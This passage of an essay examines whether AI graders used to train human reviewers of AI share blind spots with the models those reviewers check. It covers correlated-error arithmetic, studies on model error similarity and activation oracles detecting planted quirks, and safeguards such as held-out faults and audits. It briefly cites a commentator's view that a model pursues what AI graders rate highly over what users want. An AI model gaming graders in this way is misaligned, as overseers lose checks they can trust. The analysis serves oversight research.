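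Other tests also give reasons for caution about AI judgments of research. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from October 2026, reports that small changes to the setup can produce very different verdicts on whether an idea is new. If a conference used such verdicts, a paper's acceptance could depend on a detail of the software. An earlier project, *TastyBench*, found that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, though it also suggests that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

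### The argument about shared blind spots

A bad grader can harm any kind of training, but using AI to train its own supervisors raises a more specific worry. If people move towards what a grader rewards, and the grader shares blind spots with the AI they will supervise, they may miss exactly what that AI gets wrong.

Suppose an AI model writes programs that crash when a file is empty, because it tends to overlook that case. A company trains people to review this code, using a grader built on a similar model. The grader gives full marks to trainees who also miss the problem. When one trainee points it out, the grader treats her comment as irrelevant and marks her down. After a hundred practice reviews, she has learned not to check for empty files.

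Two checkers are much less useful if they miss the same things. Say the AI checks its own work before a person does, and each misses 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4 per cent. If they miss exactly the same faults, it is 20 per cent, and the second check has achieved nothing. For anything in between, the joint figure is

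m² + r × m(1 − m)

where m is the share that each one misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With r at 0.5, 12 per cent of faults get through.

So training can make a person better and the scheme worse. Imagine that before training the person missed 30 per cent of faults, independently of the AI. The two together missed 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. Training cuts the person's own misses to 20 per cent but raises the correlation to 0.5, so the pair now misses 12 per cent. A test of the person alone would record an improvement. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows what the real correlations would be.)

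There is good evidence that people, or at least students, adapt to what a grader rewards. The surgical trainees reached expert level on the metrics their tutor taught but also slowed down in ways nobody had asked for, and many PTE candidates memorised templates. But adapting to a grader often means learning something useful. Brazilian students who practised with an essay engine wrote slightly better essays, according to human markers. Supervisors might therefore gain real skill from an AI grader but also pick up some of its faults.

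The evidence that AI models share blind spots is also fairly strong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Some of this similarity may be harmless, because when one wrong answer is closer to the truth than the others, good models would tend to choose it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often anyway.

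The similarity extends to grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which mark work against a rubric faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when run at higher effort. The paper does not establish why. Both kinds of judge may have learned the same habits in training. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves, so some of the "errors" may not have been errors.

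The experiment closest to the worry about supervision involved activation oracles, which are AI models trained to report on what is going on inside another model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work by Fornasiere and colleagues, who built one oracle on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other model's fixation but was worse at detecting its own base model's. The pattern held in 20 further models that had secret words instead of fixations. The researchers had planted these quirks, and the oracles weren't grading people, but the result supports the idea that a checker built on a flawed model can be bad at finding that flaw.

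Training could also create shared blind spots. If a developer trains a model to score well with an AI grader, the faults most likely to survive are those the grader fails to detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests why a reviewer trained by AI graders might be poorly suited to checking such a model.

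The conclusion that trained supervisors will miss what the AI gets wrong is still an extrapolation, because no published experiment seems to have trained people with an AI grader and then measured whether they missed the faults of a related AI. The closest evidence is the University of Illinois experiment in which an autograder marked some wrong answers right, and students then learned less from their mistakes. The participants were programming students, and they were tested again within the same session.

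Researchers could run such an experiment by collecting programs written by one model and sorting their faults into those that a grader built on a similar model catches and those it misses. They would then train some reviewers with that grader, some with an unrelated grader and some with a human teacher, and test everyone on new programs without help. If the argument is right, reviewers trained with the similar grader should do well on the faults it catches and unusually badly on those it misses.

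If reviewers do have this problem, it will matter most where there is no other way to check who is right. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets errors pass. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this danger by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure. The best methods their AI researchers found also worked on a benchmark held back from the search. A supervisor with a blind spot does less harm in such a project than in deciding which safety problems are worth studying.

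### Better graders, few attempts and human faults

Graders are improving, and some of the weaknesses described here may not last. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a related skill, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. On eight open-ended research tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. That efficiency figure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

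TasteVal measures how well a model runs its own research, not whether it can judge someone else's, and the two skills may develop at different rates. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although they were among the best models on general tests of practical work.

Better graders would still help, even if their errors remained alike. If the AI and the person each missed only 5 per cent of faults, at most 5 per cent would get past both, compared with 20 per cent in the earlier example. In that worst case, both would miss the same faults and the person would add nothing. But errors have been found to grow more alike as models become more capable, so people may come to rely on a second AI, or a person trained by one, just as it becomes less useful as an independent check. It's hard to say whether the gain in accuracy will outweigh the loss of independence.

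Another objection is that supervisors get too few attempts to learn a grader's quirks. A peer reviewer might handle half a dozen papers a year, hardly enough to discover what raises a score, but someone who rates answers for a living can get feedback on far more work. Certification exam candidates would also get few attempts each, but so do PTE candidates, who share what they learn through coaches and forums. Unintended narrowing also takes far less practice than gaming. The surgical students changed over five operations, without trying to exploit anything.

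The objection is strongest for senior people. An experienced safety researcher who gets an occasional AI review probably won't change much, just as the experienced Navy pilots did not improve after two days in a simulator. The objection is weaker for someone trained entirely by an AI grader, who has no other standard to compare the grader with.

Human trainers also have blind spots, which they pass on to the people they train. In the TASTE discussions, 17 per cent of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A thorough AI grader might avoid both mistakes. Human reviewers can also share biases, and Yang and colleagues note that people who use the same interface or see the same task context may make correlated judgments.

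For checking an AI, however, the overlap between a trainer's mistakes and the AI's matters as well as the number of mistakes. A human teacher who misses 25 per cent of faults, but different ones from the AI, can be more useful than a grader that misses 15 per cent, but the same ones as the AI. Human teachers may also miss the same faults as the AI, because human preferences shaped it. If the people who rated its answers liked confident prose, the model will have learned to write confidently, and a human teacher may be just as easily impressed. A company would have to measure how much human and AI errors overlap on a particular job.

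### Changing the grader and keeping some measures back

One safeguard is to train people with a grader from a different company than the one that made the AI they will supervise, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, which suggests that changing developers helps. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The second result probably deserves more weight here because it comes from models judging which of two answers was better, which is closer to grading than answering multiple-choice questions is.

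A company would do better to choose a grader by comparing its errors with those of the supervised AI than by looking at who made it. It could run both on work with known faults and count how often they miss the same ones. A different kind of grader, such as unit tests, may help more than another language model. Unit tests also miss some faults, but clever wording can't make a broken program pass them. Rotating graders also makes gaming harder, since a trick has to work on all of them.

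A company might check a grader by asking it the same question in two ways and distrusting it if the answers conflict. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this kind of check fails when models share a self-consistent error, because there is no contradiction to find. If every model treats an empty file as harmless, rewording the question won't reveal the mistake.

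Held-out measures are more promising. A company can plant known faults in the work that trainees review and leave some kinds of fault out of the training and feedback. If trainees' detection rate then rose from 60 to 85 per cent for the taught kinds but fell from 60 to 45 per cent for the untaught kinds, that would be a clear warning that training had narrowed what they catch. If each test had 100 untaught faults, treated as independent, the standard error of the change would be about seven points, so a 15-point drop would be unlikely to be chance. A test with only ten untaught faults could easily miss a drop that size.

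The untaught faults should include some that the grader is known to miss, since these are the ones at issue. They also have to stay secret, because once trainees start to recognise a kind of planted fault, it becomes part of the training and the company needs a new one. Testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, which is a real limitation when the supervised AI may know more about the subject than they do.

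Another option is for a human instructor to use the AI's data. In the McGill trial, students did better when a person explained the errors the AI had detected than when the AI gave its own instructions. An experienced reviewer could likewise go through an AI's comments with a trainee, discard the wrong ones and point out what the AI missed. This only helps with shared blind spots if the instructor learned the job some other way, and in a few years many instructors may have learned it from the same graders.

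### Human audits and the size of the penalty

The last safeguard is for people to redo a sample of the work from scratch. They should not see the AI's mark or the original answer, because a person who only confirms an existing label may repeat its mistake. The auditors also need enough time. In TASTE, researchers who judged proposals alone agreed barely more often than chance, and auditors with so little agreement couldn't tell a good reviewer from a bad one. Discussion helped, but only for judgments the researchers held with strong confidence.

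An audit can also deter gaming, if being caught costs enough. Let a be the share of work that gets audited, d the chance that an audit detects gaming, G what a person gains by gaming one piece of work, and P the penalty. A gamer who is caught loses the gain and pays the penalty as well. Gaming doesn't pay if

(1 − ad)G < adP, or P > G(1 − ad) / ad

Suppose auditors check 10 per cent of the work and catch 58 per cent of gaming, the share of heavily templated essays that Pearson's detector caught in its test. Then ad is 0.058, and the penalty must exceed

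0.942 / 0.058 ≈ 16

times the gain. If gaming a rating saves two dollars' worth of time, the penalty has to be more than about $32. Auditing 20 per cent of the work would bring the multiple down to just under 8.

A more suspicious auditor doesn't necessarily help. Pearson's human readers flagged 84 per cent of the answers that an earlier reading had flagged, but also 39 per cent of those it had cleared. If auditors caught gaming and accused honest workers at those rates, honest work would carry a risk too, and only the difference between the two rates would deter anyone. At a 10 per cent audit rate, the penalty would have to exceed

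0.916 / (0.1 × (0.84 − 0.39)) ≈ 20

times the gain. The scheme would need a larger penalty than before and would impose it on many innocent people.

A fine of 16 or 20 times the gain may be impractical for low-paid workers, and in some places illegal. Losing the job is a more realistic penalty, and it can work because gaming is usually a habit. If each gamed rating has an independent 5.8 per cent chance of detection, someone who games 50 ratings has a 95 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

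Repeated uses of a trick often aren't detected independently, though. The 58 per cent is an average across essays, and the detector did worse on templates that weren't on its list. A rater who finds a trick that the auditors don't recognise is no more likely to be caught using it 50 times than once. Penalties also can't deter the trainee who ignores empty files, because she thinks she is doing the job properly. The audit can only help her if someone shows her the faults she missed.
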